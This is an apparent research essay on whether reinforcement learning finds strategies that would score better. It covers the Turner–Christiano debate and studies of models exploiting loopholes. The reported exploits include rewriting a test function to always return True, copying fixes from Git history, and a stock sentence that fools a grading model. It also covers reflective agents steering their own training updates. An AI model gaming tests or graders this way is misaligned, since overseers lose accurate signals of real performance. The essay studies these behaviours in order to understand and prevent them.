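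Their training method is a fairer test because it doesn't rely on such hindsight. It divides rollouts between the ordinary prompt and prompts that ask for one of the five strategies, favouring the prompts that seem most likely to produce a mix of successes and failures. On held-out problems where the base model had failed all 16 attempts, the resulting model solved 26%, while a model trained by GRPO with the same number of rollouts solved 17%. Cui and colleagues also found that some strategies became harder to elicit during ordinary GRPO before the model had started to use them unprompted. Their experiments cover only Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

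### The case that training can go further

Reinforcement learning can discover strategies without starting from a base model. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started from random play and found new openings in Go. Yue and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on Go and Atari games, where agents often discovered new strategies.

But strategies are much easier to discover in Go than in language tasks. A player has at most 361 points to place a stone on, and every game has a winner. In self-play the opponent is about equally strong, so training nearly always produces both wins and losses to compare. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead during training and learned from the results, which gave it better moves to imitate than its network would have chosen without search. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, often with no reward until the end, and on a hard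 problem it may never succeed.

*ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a language model solve some problems that its base model fails to solve even under extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, then compared ProRL models with their base model question by question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts depending on the task.

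The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance would explain some changes in each direction, but not why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model solved every problem when allowed 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, however, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model at the largest number of attempts shown.

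Abdulsalam and colleagues provide better evidence of new strategies, because they controlled all of their base model's training data. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols, whose rules replace short strings with single symbols, one step at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. Harder problems couldn't be solved step by step within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts that merged several steps into one. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

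The base model never solved any of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, whereas the trained model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step of a solution. They found that the model increasingly used valid shortcuts as reinforcement learning went on. These shortcuts began to spread around training step 5,000 and became more common than single steps around step 12,500, so a run of a few hundred training steps would have shown little of this.

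The model probably learned the shortcut on easier problems first. The base model could occasionally solve some problems that were only slightly too long, and the training set included problems of that length. A shortcut that earned reward on these problems could then carry over to the hardest ones, which the training set left out. In this way, training can produce a strategy that would not appear in any realistic number of samples from the base model.

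A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, used logic circuits. Of 160 circuits too long to simplify one gate at a time, the trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts. The version it started from rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the trained model correctly used a related shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that shortcut.

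Other studies have found conflicting evidence about how readily models combine skills they already have. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models could then handle more numbers and new arrangements of the operations. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, yet mostly failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

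The choice of training tasks may explain much of this difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% instead of 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that training on combined tasks carries over to the individual skills better than the reverse. So a coding model that can find files, edit them and interpret test results won't necessarily combine these skills to exploit a loophole. It is more likely to do so if its training tasks reward long sequences of such actions, as software engineering tasks usually do.

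### Where the dispute stands

As of October 2026, the two sides disagree more about what counts as a new strategy than about the facts. Strictly speaking, no strategy is new, because a language model gives every possible output some probability. Wu and colleagues accept that training can make a solution that was almost never sampled easy to sample, but they find that this is uncommon. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that the base model has to supply the parts of a new strategy. The best-supported view is that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing strategies more reliable, but can also assemble new ones if the base model has the parts and easier tasks reward them.

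Common training methods, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to cause the loss of coverage. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for answers whose hidden states differed from those of other answers to the same prompt. The trained model then no longer did worse than its base model when both were given many attempts at each problem. Nguyen and colleagues got broader coverage by training only on problems where the model's single most likely answer was wrong, and by penalising the model for forgetting its earlier behaviour.

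The main open question is what much longer training does to the largest models. These studies used open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and puzzles. An overseer can sample from the base model to list strategies that training could strengthen, but the list may be incomplete.

### Availability depends on the whole pipeline

Everything that happens to a model before reinforcement learning affects what it samples. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) showed this in *Select and Improve* by teaching a small Qwen model a disguised form of arithmetic from worked solutions. Some copies saw only solutions that worked forwards through the calculation, some only solutions that worked backwards, and some an even mix. All started at about 80% accuracy on short problems.

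Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran the same reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only copies levelled off at around 60% and the backward-only copies at around 50%, while the mixed copies reached at least 95%. The starting scores alone gave no reason to expect such different results. The mixed copies had learned to choose the method that suited each problem, and the researchers saw no new methods emerge in any of the copies.

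Pretraining text matters for the same reason. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. Their model developed shortcuts reliably only when such chains were common enough. The same number of reductions didn't help if they were more scattered.

A few demonstrations can also make a large difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round, they chose 20 hard problems, half of which the model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. These results don't show that reinforcement learning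 can extend a base model's abilities on its own, but developers rarely use it that way.

Even a short hint in the prompt can change which strategies a model samples. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, a short instruction shifted the model's solutions 88% as far as full worked examples did. They then trained the model to use the successful solutions without the instruction. A coding prompt with an instruction to make the tests pass by any means might similarly shift a model toward rewriting tests, and so might forum posts in the pretraining text about deleting tests that fail. Demonstrations from another model could also pass on the habit, as the contaminated demonstrations did in the Countdown-Code experiment. A model that steered its own exploration could change what it samples without outside help.

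A team should therefore check availability on the model about to enter reinforcement learning, using the prompts from that run. Results from sampling the pretrained model no longer apply once the team has trained it on thousands of demonstrations. Since training can assemble a strategy from parts, the team should check the parts as well. For example, it could start some rollouts with the test file already open and count how often the model edits the file.

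## Is "it would score better" a good reason to predict what training produces?

An engineer who knows how often a model uses a strategy at the start of training, how much reward the strategy earns, and which other strategies compete with it can often work out how training will affect it. Usually, people know only that a strategy would score better than what the model does now, and they have to decide how much that tells them about what training will produce. Alex Turner and Paul Christiano argued about this in 2022, in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*.

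### Christiano's case for reasoning from the score

Christiano agreed that policies learned through reinforcement learning probably aren't pure optimizers of anything, and that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy. But he objected to a passage in which Turner said he knew of no good mechanistic story for very capable AIs ending up mainly optimizing their reward. If the question is whether gradient descent will learn model A or model B, Christiano wrote, A's lower loss is "a strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" for its learning A. A prima facie reason is one that holds until something outweighs it. Training might get stuck on the way to A, but he thought A's lower loss would still be a reason to expect it.

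He added that the argument isn't a theorem and that he welcomed concrete accounts of how gradient descent falls short. But he found the objection that gradient descent is greedy and local too general, because it doesn't identify which better-scoring models training will miss.

Christiano's example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which learned by predicting the next token of existing text. He asked why Turner wasn't surprised that such a model ever deals with the meanings of words, instead of only with statistical associations between them. At the start of training, nothing in the network relates to meaning, so if gradient descent could only strengthen kinds of thinking that were already there, it would have nothing related to meaning to strengthen.

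An example with invented figures shows how a model can begin to learn a skill. Suppose a text reads "She paid the cheque in at the" and the next word is "bank". The loss on that word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A network that uses only the last two words might give "bank" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. A slight sensitivity to the word "cheque" might raise that to 2% and cut the loss to 3.9. A good grasp of what people do with cheques might raise it to 50%, for a loss of 0.7. Because the first small step already lowers the loss, training can take it long before the model has anything like the full skill.

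Christiano has also said that, to predict GPT-3's output on a new input, he would ask what the best next-token prediction would be for a system with GPT-3's knowledge and reasoning ability. He thinks this would be a very strong entry in a competition to write short pieces of advice for predicting the model. That seems right, but the advice depends heavily on knowing what the model knows and can do, and the training objective doesn't supply that information.

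### An outcome is not a cause

Turner replied that a lower loss isn't a mechanistic explanation, by which he means an account of the causal chain that makes something happen. A lower loss is at most a reason to expect something to happen, though he allowed that it might be a good reason.

In another discussion he gave the example of a gunsmith who understands the basics of natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, and concludes that wolves will develop them given enough time. The gunsmith is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle.

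If a model A would score better than the current model, how much that helps predict that training will produce A depends on how far apart the two models are. The gradient reflects only the effects of small changes to the parameters. If A is a slight modification of the current model, its better score is therefore a large part of what would cause training to produce it. If A is far away, its score has no effect until training gets close to it, so predicting A also requires assuming that a series of steps leads there and that nearly all of them improve the score.

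Christiano's example makes this assumption plausible for word meanings, but the gunsmith can't make the same case for rifles, because half a rifle is no use to a wolf. Anyone who predicts that training will find a distant strategy should be able to describe a partial version and explain why it would already score better. For a coding model that gets credit for each passing test, disabling one test is such a partial version.

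Turner instead asks what each update strengthens. Suppose an agent gets reward for finishing mazes, and it finished some of them by moving right. Training will favour computations that choose "right" when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. Turner therefore expects the agent to develop some representation of exits and walls. He sees no comparable reason for it to represent the number stored in the computer's reward register, because it can choose its moves without knowing that number. This approach gives a more specific prediction than asking what would score better, though it requires a guess about which computations produced the successful moves.

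He also questioned whether GPT-3 was a fair comparison. Supervised learning provides exact gradients towards the desired output, but reinforcement learning doesn't, and this difference matters most for rare strategies. GPT-3's success is therefore good evidence about training on text but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

Christiano had anticipated this kind of objection. He pointed out that doing the task and getting reward differ even in ordinary, intended behaviour, unless the designers are extremely careful about the reward. Some of the model's rollouts will therefore already score slightly higher than they should, and training can compare these with the rest without the model first having to find an unusual strategy by chance.

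Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that this answer works if reward matches the task almost perfectly except in one extreme case, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward. A model could then finish training without ever encountering that case. But if small mismatches are common, the model keeps getting evidence about them. A model trained on human ratings, for example, can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that regularization, a family of methods that make training favour some models regardless of their reward, could outweigh a small but steady advantage.

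Small advantages are also slow to take effect. Under plain policy gradient, a strategy that starts at 10% probability and scores 0.01 higher than the alternative takes about 1,330 units of training to reach 50%. A loophole that starts at 0.1% and scores 1 higher takes about 1,010. So it isn't obvious that training will pick up constant small mismatches before rare large ones. The small ones appear in nearly every batch, so learning them depends less on luck, but noise in the ratings can easily hide an advantage of 0.01.

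### The argument from evolution

Turner's best-known objection is that selecting for something doesn't in general produce an agent that optimizes for it. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies carried by relatives. But it produced humans, who mostly don't try to maximize it and often use contraception. Turner concludes that the argument "we select for X, so we get an agent that optimizes X" is invalid, and that anyone who makes it about AI needs further support.

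Turner is right about the logic, since one counterexample refutes a general rule. Christiano thought this a much stronger argument than Turner's other argument from human psychology, that people don't simply pursue the reward signals in their brains. But Christiano didn't see how to tell from it in what particular way training would fall short. He also thought that humans do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it.

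"Optimizes X" can describe an agent's aims or its behaviour, and evolution provides quite different evidence about the two. Natural selection produced eyes, wings, camouflage and parental care, all of which raised fitness, in organisms that had no concept of fitness. If a strategy is a way of behaving, whatever the motive, then evolution is one of the best examples of selection producing useful strategies. The mismatch Turner points to is in what humans want, and whether AI models come to want reward is a separate question from whether they learn useful strategies.

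Contraception is also a poor counterexample for behaviour. Effective modern contraceptives have been widespread for only a few generations, and the human desires involved are much older. Their use shows that behaviour shaped in one environment can score badly in another. An overseer should worry about that, but it doesn't show which strategies selection produces in the environment where it operates.

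*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes a closer comparison, in reply to a book chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". A breeder decides which environments the animals are exposed to, much as developers decide what goes into a model's training data. Breeders also have a standard formula, the breeder's equation, which happens to separate the two halves of this dispute:

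R = h² × S

Here S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the flock's, h² is the heritability of the trait (roughly, the share of its variation due to genes that parents pass on), and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If a flock of sheep averages 60 kg, the breeder chooses parents that average 70 kg, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average about 63 kg. If the sheep were genetically identical, heritability would be zero and even strong selection would make no progress.

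The replicator equation, dp/dt = D × p(1 − p), has much the same structure. Here p is the probability that the model uses the strategy, D is the strategy's reward advantage, and p(1 − p) is the variance across rollouts in whether the model uses it. "It would score better" is a claim about D alone. If there is no variation, p doesn't change however large D is, which is what the gunsmith overlooked.

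Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a more ambitious use of the evolution analogy. Some people argue that since human capabilities took off far faster than genes could change, AI capabilities might take off during training. Pope replies that the human takeoff had causes specific to evolution, and compares evolution with the learning an animal does in its lifetime. That comparison also matters here because evolution changes genomes, and most of what an animal learns dies with it, whereas gradient descent changes the network that does the task. Examples from evolution can disprove a claim about all selection processes, but they're a poor basis for estimating how often gradient descent finds a useful strategy.

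### The blueberry in the maze

In reinforcement learning, a model's own behaviour helps determine what it is trained on. Turner illustrated this with an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for getting a raspberry, and now plans its actions to get raspberries. Its new task also has a blueberry worth 100, which it can reach only through a maze. Fetching the blueberry would score better, but if the agent never enters the maze, it never receives that reward, so training doesn't make it more likely to go there.

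This could happen without any foresight, because the agent seldom explores. Its advantage from the blueberry is 99. In the two-strategy model, the waiting time is therefore about 10 units if the agent reaches the blueberry in one attempt in a thousand, and about 10,000 units if it does so in one in a million. The large reward makes up for only about a hundredfold drop in how often the agent reaches the blueberry. At one in a million, the agent would probably never reach it in a run of a few hundred steps.

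Turner also suggested that a reflective agent might stay out of the maze on purpose. It could predict that getting the blueberry would trigger an update that made it seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries. Since its plans are about collecting raspberries, it would avoid the maze, and the expected update towards blueberries would be zero.

The commenter jacob_cannell thought this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict the effects of future updates must have a model of the future, and that the same model would predict the reward of 100. Any sensible agent of this kind, in his view, would get the blueberry unless something else weighed against it. He said he would bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would go for the blueberry.

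Turner answered that people understood vices long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry. They noticed that indulging in a vice makes a person more likely to indulge again, and some avoided it for that reason. He also said he was describing only one set of conditions under which training would fail to reach the highest reward, and that he wasn't sure when an agent would behave like this.

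To resolve the disagreement, we need to know how the agent ranks the futures it predicts. EfficientZero ranks them by estimated reward, so it should go to the blueberry once it predicts a reward of 100 there. An agent that ranks futures by the number of raspberries could make the same prediction and stay away. jacob_cannell's reply therefore shows that foresight alone doesn't lead an agent to avoid the blueberry, but it doesn't rule out that some agents would. Even a planner that ranks futures by reward also needs a basis for the estimate of 100. If it has only ever encountered raspberries, it may not know what a blueberry is worth, and then it has no particular reason to enter the maze.

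It is easier to imagine a language model deliberately avoiding a rewarded strategy, because it can read about a reward before ever receiving it. A coding model might expect that rewriting the tests would earn reward, and that the reward would make it rewrite tests in future, so it might avoid ever doing it. It would have to be very consistent. If it rewrote the tests in one rollout in 10,000, a run of 59,000 rollouts would have about six rewarded examples, and each would tend to make the next more likely.

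### When several strategies score equally well

Turner's post also makes an argument from competition. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment. Training that selects for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent pursuing any of the three would behave the same way and earn the same score, unless something separated them, for instance if somebody put a red object somewhere other than the goal.

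Millions of rules can tie for the best training score. A rule that answers yes or no from ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs. If the training data covers 1,000 of them, then 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, get every training example right and differ only on the remaining 24 inputs. The training score can't favour any one of these rules over another.

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, a learner still tends to settle on some rather than others. This tendency is called inductive bias, and it comes from the network's architecture, its starting parameters, the training algorithm and whatever the model learned before. People who predict that a model will learn the obvious rule often rely on such a bias without mentioning it. Turner gives the example of training a model on human approval, which selects equally for seeking approval and for seeking approval only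 until next year. Most people would object that the second rule is more complicated. Turner would agree, but point out that they are now reasoning from what is easy to learn instead of from the score.

When training penalizes drift from the starting model, the formula for the best policy also gives how much more a strategy must score to overcome such a bias. If one strategy starts out a thousand times more common than another, the rarer one ends up ahead only if it scores more than β × ln 1,000 higher, or about 6.9β, where β is the strength of the penalty. For β = 0.1, that is 0.69. So a higher score is a good reason to predict that training will produce a strategy when the margin is large compared with the learner's bias, but it may be a poor reason when the margin is small.

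Between about 2018 and 2020, researchers found well-known examples of this in image classifiers and called it shortcut learning. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose the texture about 78% of the time. Texture was good enough for most of the photographs, so the network could classify them without learning the shapes of objects, which most people would have thought necessary.

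The researchers then trained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer helped identify the object. This network chose the shape about 81% of the time. This kind of network could have used shape all along, and it did so once relying on texture no longer produced a good score.

In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images where two strategies would score almost equally well. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the right label. The networks relied on the digit. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs still contained the answer. Networks can learn to tell cars from trucks, and at the start of training, using the photograph would have scored far better than guessing. But the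 digit was simpler, and once a network could read it, using the photograph as well could barely improve its score.

These supervised networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, and their preference for texture may not tell us much about current models, but they are still useful for testing the arguments. The texture strategy was unintended, useful and available, and the networks learned it, which fits the expectation. But someone who knew only the strategies' scores could not have predicted that the networks would learn texture instead of shape, or the digit instead of the photograph.

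When several strategies earn the same reward, it is easier to predict that training will produce one of them than to predict which one. Suppose a coding model has ten ways of passing the tests without fixing the program, each with a starting probability of 0.0001 and the same reward. Under the replicator equation, the ten together grow exactly as a single strategy with a starting probability of 0.001 would. An overseer can therefore be fairly confident that training will produce some exploit without knowing which one, and that is enough for many purposes.

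### Which objections defeat which claim

Training does not always produce the strategy that would score better. Shah's networks ignored a useful strategy that they could have learned, and an agent that never enters the maze won't learn to fetch the blueberry. These examples are enough to show this without the evolution analogy.

The presumption does better, because it already allows for specific reasons to expect an exception. Most of Turner's objections supply such reasons. An engineer can check each one for a particular loophole, and the presumption can't replace that check. Someone who knows that a strategy would score better, but can't say how a model would come to try it, has a much weaker case than someone who has seen a model try it in a few rollouts.

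Turner and Christiano are also closer on loopholes than their exchange suggests. Turner granted that if an agent were forced to tamper with its own reward during training, it would become an agent that does so. He said his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents interfering with their own training. He has since written that his post *Reward is not the optimization target* was never about models that find unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. Reward hacking by itself therefore doesn't refute the post.

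They do disagree about who has the burden of proof. If a strategy would score better, Christiano expects training to find it unless someone identifies what will go wrong. Turner doesn't take that prediction very seriously until he hears how training would find the strategy. Researchers could compare these approaches by using each to predict the results of actual training runs. Neither proposed the tests below, but the predictions follow fairly naturally from what they wrote. Each test uses a coding environment with a loophole that researchers have already confirmed earns full reward.

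| Change to the training run | Prediction from the score | Prediction from the route |
|---|---|---|
| Make the loophole pay more | More runs adopt it | More runs adopt it, but only where the model sometimes samples it |
| Start from a model that samples it far less often | Adoption comes later, but most long runs still get there | Many runs never adopt it |
| Add a second loophole that pays the same | One of them wins, with no forecast of which | The one that is more common or easier to learn wins |
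| Insert a few rollouts that use the loophole | Little effect on where long runs end up | Many runs that would have missed it now adopt it |

Inserting rollouts is probably the most informative test, because it changes only whether the model experiences a strategy, not how much reward the strategy earns. If a handful of examples turned most of the failures into successes, then the score was a good predictor of which strategies training favours once the model has experienced them, but a poor predictor of which ones it reaches unaided. If models still passed over the loophole after many rewarded examples, even though no other strategy scored as well, the result would surprise both Turner and Christiano. It would also be close to the demonstration Cotra asked doubters to produce, provided that somebody had predicted what the model would do instead.

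## Do trained models take the loopholes left open to them?

Researchers have run experiments similar to some of these tests, mostly in 2026. Before that, people who expected trained models to take loopholes relied mainly on stories from individual projects. These stories can't show how often models do this, but a few compare learners that faced the same loophole.

### The record of surprises

Dharna and colleagues published their collection in August 2026. Of its 26 cases, 16 are newly documented. The collection is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and many other researchers gave first-hand accounts of programs that improve through mutation and selection. One of those accounts describes simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred for horizontal speed in the 1990s. He wanted them to walk, but some evolved into tall, rigid bodies that scored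 well by falling over.

Mikayel Samvelyan and his team used StarCraft II, a war game, to test whether groups of reinforcement learning agents could cooperate. The team rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' shields as well as their health. Some units' shields grow back, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and attack again. In early runs without the damage reward, the agents found a flaw in the environment. They ran out of the area where the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle fairly well.

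Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting them into tools. The agent first learned to imitate human players, and then got reward for obtaining certain items. A quirk of the game's recipe book can make an item appear in a player's inventory that the player never crafted. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it, and the agent learned to earn reward this way. Another agent, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not learn to do this. The researchers suspect that this second agent had a stronger habit of making the basic tools properly.

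In the dungeon game NetHack, Martin Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives at least four levels down. Their agent succeeded 40% of the time while still on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate. Every monster's appearance then kept changing, and often one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only the appearance. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. Klissarov's team thought their agent might have found it because it explored better, helped by extra rewards based on a language model's assessments of progress in the game.

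In both Minecraft and NetHack, then, one learner used a loophole that another had not used, and the reward for using it doesn't explain the difference.

Language models exploit software environments in similar ways. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training models with reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, describes models that were trained to fix programs and earned reward by looking up the official fix in the project's Git history, which stores every past change to the code. Others copied the missing function from a leftover build of the same program. The developers responded by deleting the history and the leftover builds.

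### Loopholes that nobody counts

Dharna and colleagues collected only surprising cases, so their 26 examples don't show how often trained models exploit the loopholes available to them. The rate could be about 90% (26 of 29 loopholes) or 1% (26 of 2,600).

Asking researchers to report the loopholes their models missed would help only a little, because they usually don't know about them. The NetHack team learned of the flaw in the reward function when an agent used it. Many environments probably contain undiscovered flaws that no agent has used yet. Models may also take loopholes without anyone noticing, so the collection is missing successes too, and it isn't obvious whether it omits more misses or more successes.

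Benchmarks usually report how often finished models cheat, whereas the presumption is about the share of open loopholes that models learn to use in training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of it tuned with reinforcement learning, 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning made exploits more common in that family. But a model could cheat in 14% of its attempts by using the same loophole each time and ignoring fifty others.

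*EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking, such as fooling a learned grader and tampering with test files, into one rate. It asks researchers to state what they counted, whether the model could read the tests, how many independent runs they did, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. The most useful study for judging the presumption opens a known loophole to several models and reports what each one did.

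### Open loopholes that training passed over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) bases an experiment of this kind on a number game. The player has to reach a target by arithmetic from a few given numbers, using each exactly once. The model receives the game as two short Python files. solution.py contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for an expression, and test.py contains a function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files in full, with its solution filled in.

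It can therefore cheat by changing the numbers or the target in solution.py to fit an expression it has already found, or by changing the function in test.py to always return True.

The environment computes two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file accepts the returned solution, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the solution is correct for the original problem. Training uses the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, while the true reward is used only for measurement. An answer counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so nobody has to judge whether the model meant to cheat. The game is artificial, but the loophole is realistic, since Anthropic and others have reported models tampering with tests in production training.

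This loophole is very easy to use, because the model already has to write out the test file in every answer and can cheat by writing a shorter one. A model that often fails to find a solution also earns much more reward by cheating than by trying to solve the task honestly.

Khalifa and colleagues ran GRPO on eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and both began hacking as their honest performance levelled off. The other six kept getting better at the game, which may partly explain why they did not learn to hack, since their improvement reduced what cheating could add.

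Two of the eight models learned to hack, but eight is a small sample. If the models were drawn at random from all language models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that learn to hack would run from about 3% to 65%. They are far from random, because they come from two families and all faced the same two tricks. Still, the result shows that a loophole can be obvious, rewarded and open throughout training without most models using it.

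A study of a larger set of loopholes found a similar result. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. For each type, the researchers wrote a checking program that the exploit could fool and a secure checker to detect when it had. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular phrase as a comment, and the hardest would challenge the best open coding models. Every problem description contained a hint from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit.

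EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. That measure was still too high, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak checker accepted.

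Some of the 26 exploits may have been too hard for these models, so not every missed exploit counts against the expectation. But the models learned to hack faster when the prompt asked for it, because they looked for exploits more often, even though an exploit earned the same reward. Reward hacking on coding tasks is not always so hard to elicit. Models learned to do it in runs by Deng and colleagues, who built two loophole environments from LeetCode programming problems.

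In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and used another language model to judge its answers. One of their judges accepted the same stock sentence on 90% of problems. The sentence claimed that the answer was correct and could be proven, but it contained no mathematics. The model in training could solve only about 17% of the harder problems, so it would have received far more reward by repeating that sentence every time.

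In three runs of 300 steps against this judge, the model never learned to use the sentence or any of 13 other kinds of empty answer. Of the 174,760 answers that Lyu and colleagues sampled from the base model, only 19 were of these kinds, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, the 76,800 rollouts in each training run would include about eight. A similar run against another flawed judge contained five. A handful of attempts evidently isn't always enough to make a loophole common, even if the judge rewards most of them.

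### What a few demonstrations change

Khalifa and colleagues then did something similar to inserting rollouts that use the loophole, but before reinforcement learning began. Developers often prepare a small model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions to the number game from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and these cheats stayed in because the filter checked only the proxy reward. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

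After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate quickly, and models that had ignored the loophole before began to exploit it within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80 to 90% of their answers at the peak of training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% in the final test. Both models got worse at the real game during training. They gave up correct solutions that would have earned just as much reward, probably because rewriting the test is more reliable than doing the arithmetic and works every time.

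Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so something other than the cheats in the demonstrations might have caused the hacking. To check, the researchers removed the cheats from the demonstrations and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again with the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout.

Llama3.1-8B saw the same demonstrations but hardly ever hacked, and the hacking rates of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why these models responded so little to the cheats, but they didn't test the idea.

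The resistant models might simply have seen too few cheats. Khalifa and colleagues therefore prepared smaller sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and repeated the experiment with three models of about 3 billion parameters. Hacking began later with 5% than with 10% or 20% in all three. The approximate rates at which it levelled off were:

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
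|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

The Llama result suggests that the share of cheats matters more than their number. The model stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 demonstrations, but reached about 80% after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The larger set also gave the model far more practice at solving the game honestly.

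Demonstrations can also reduce hacking. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking in about 60% of its answers. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, 5% of which were cheats, it levelled off at about 19%. The 1,900 honest demonstrations may have taught it to play well enough that it had less to gain from cheating.

Lyu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their flawed judges. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with the 14 kinds of empty answer, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then trained it against the judge it had previously failed to exploit. It exploited the judge in all three runs, compared with none of the three runs without the planted answers.

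No developer would overlook planted answers that made up a quarter of the data. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two kinds of empty answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. The model learned to exploit the judge in all six. They could also predict which kind the model would exploit first by multiplying how often it produced each kind before reinforcement learning by how often the judge accepted that kind. The kind with the highest product came first in these six runs and in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. By then, the model had typically been rewarded for that kind several hundred times, whereas in a run without planted answers it had made only a handful of attempts.

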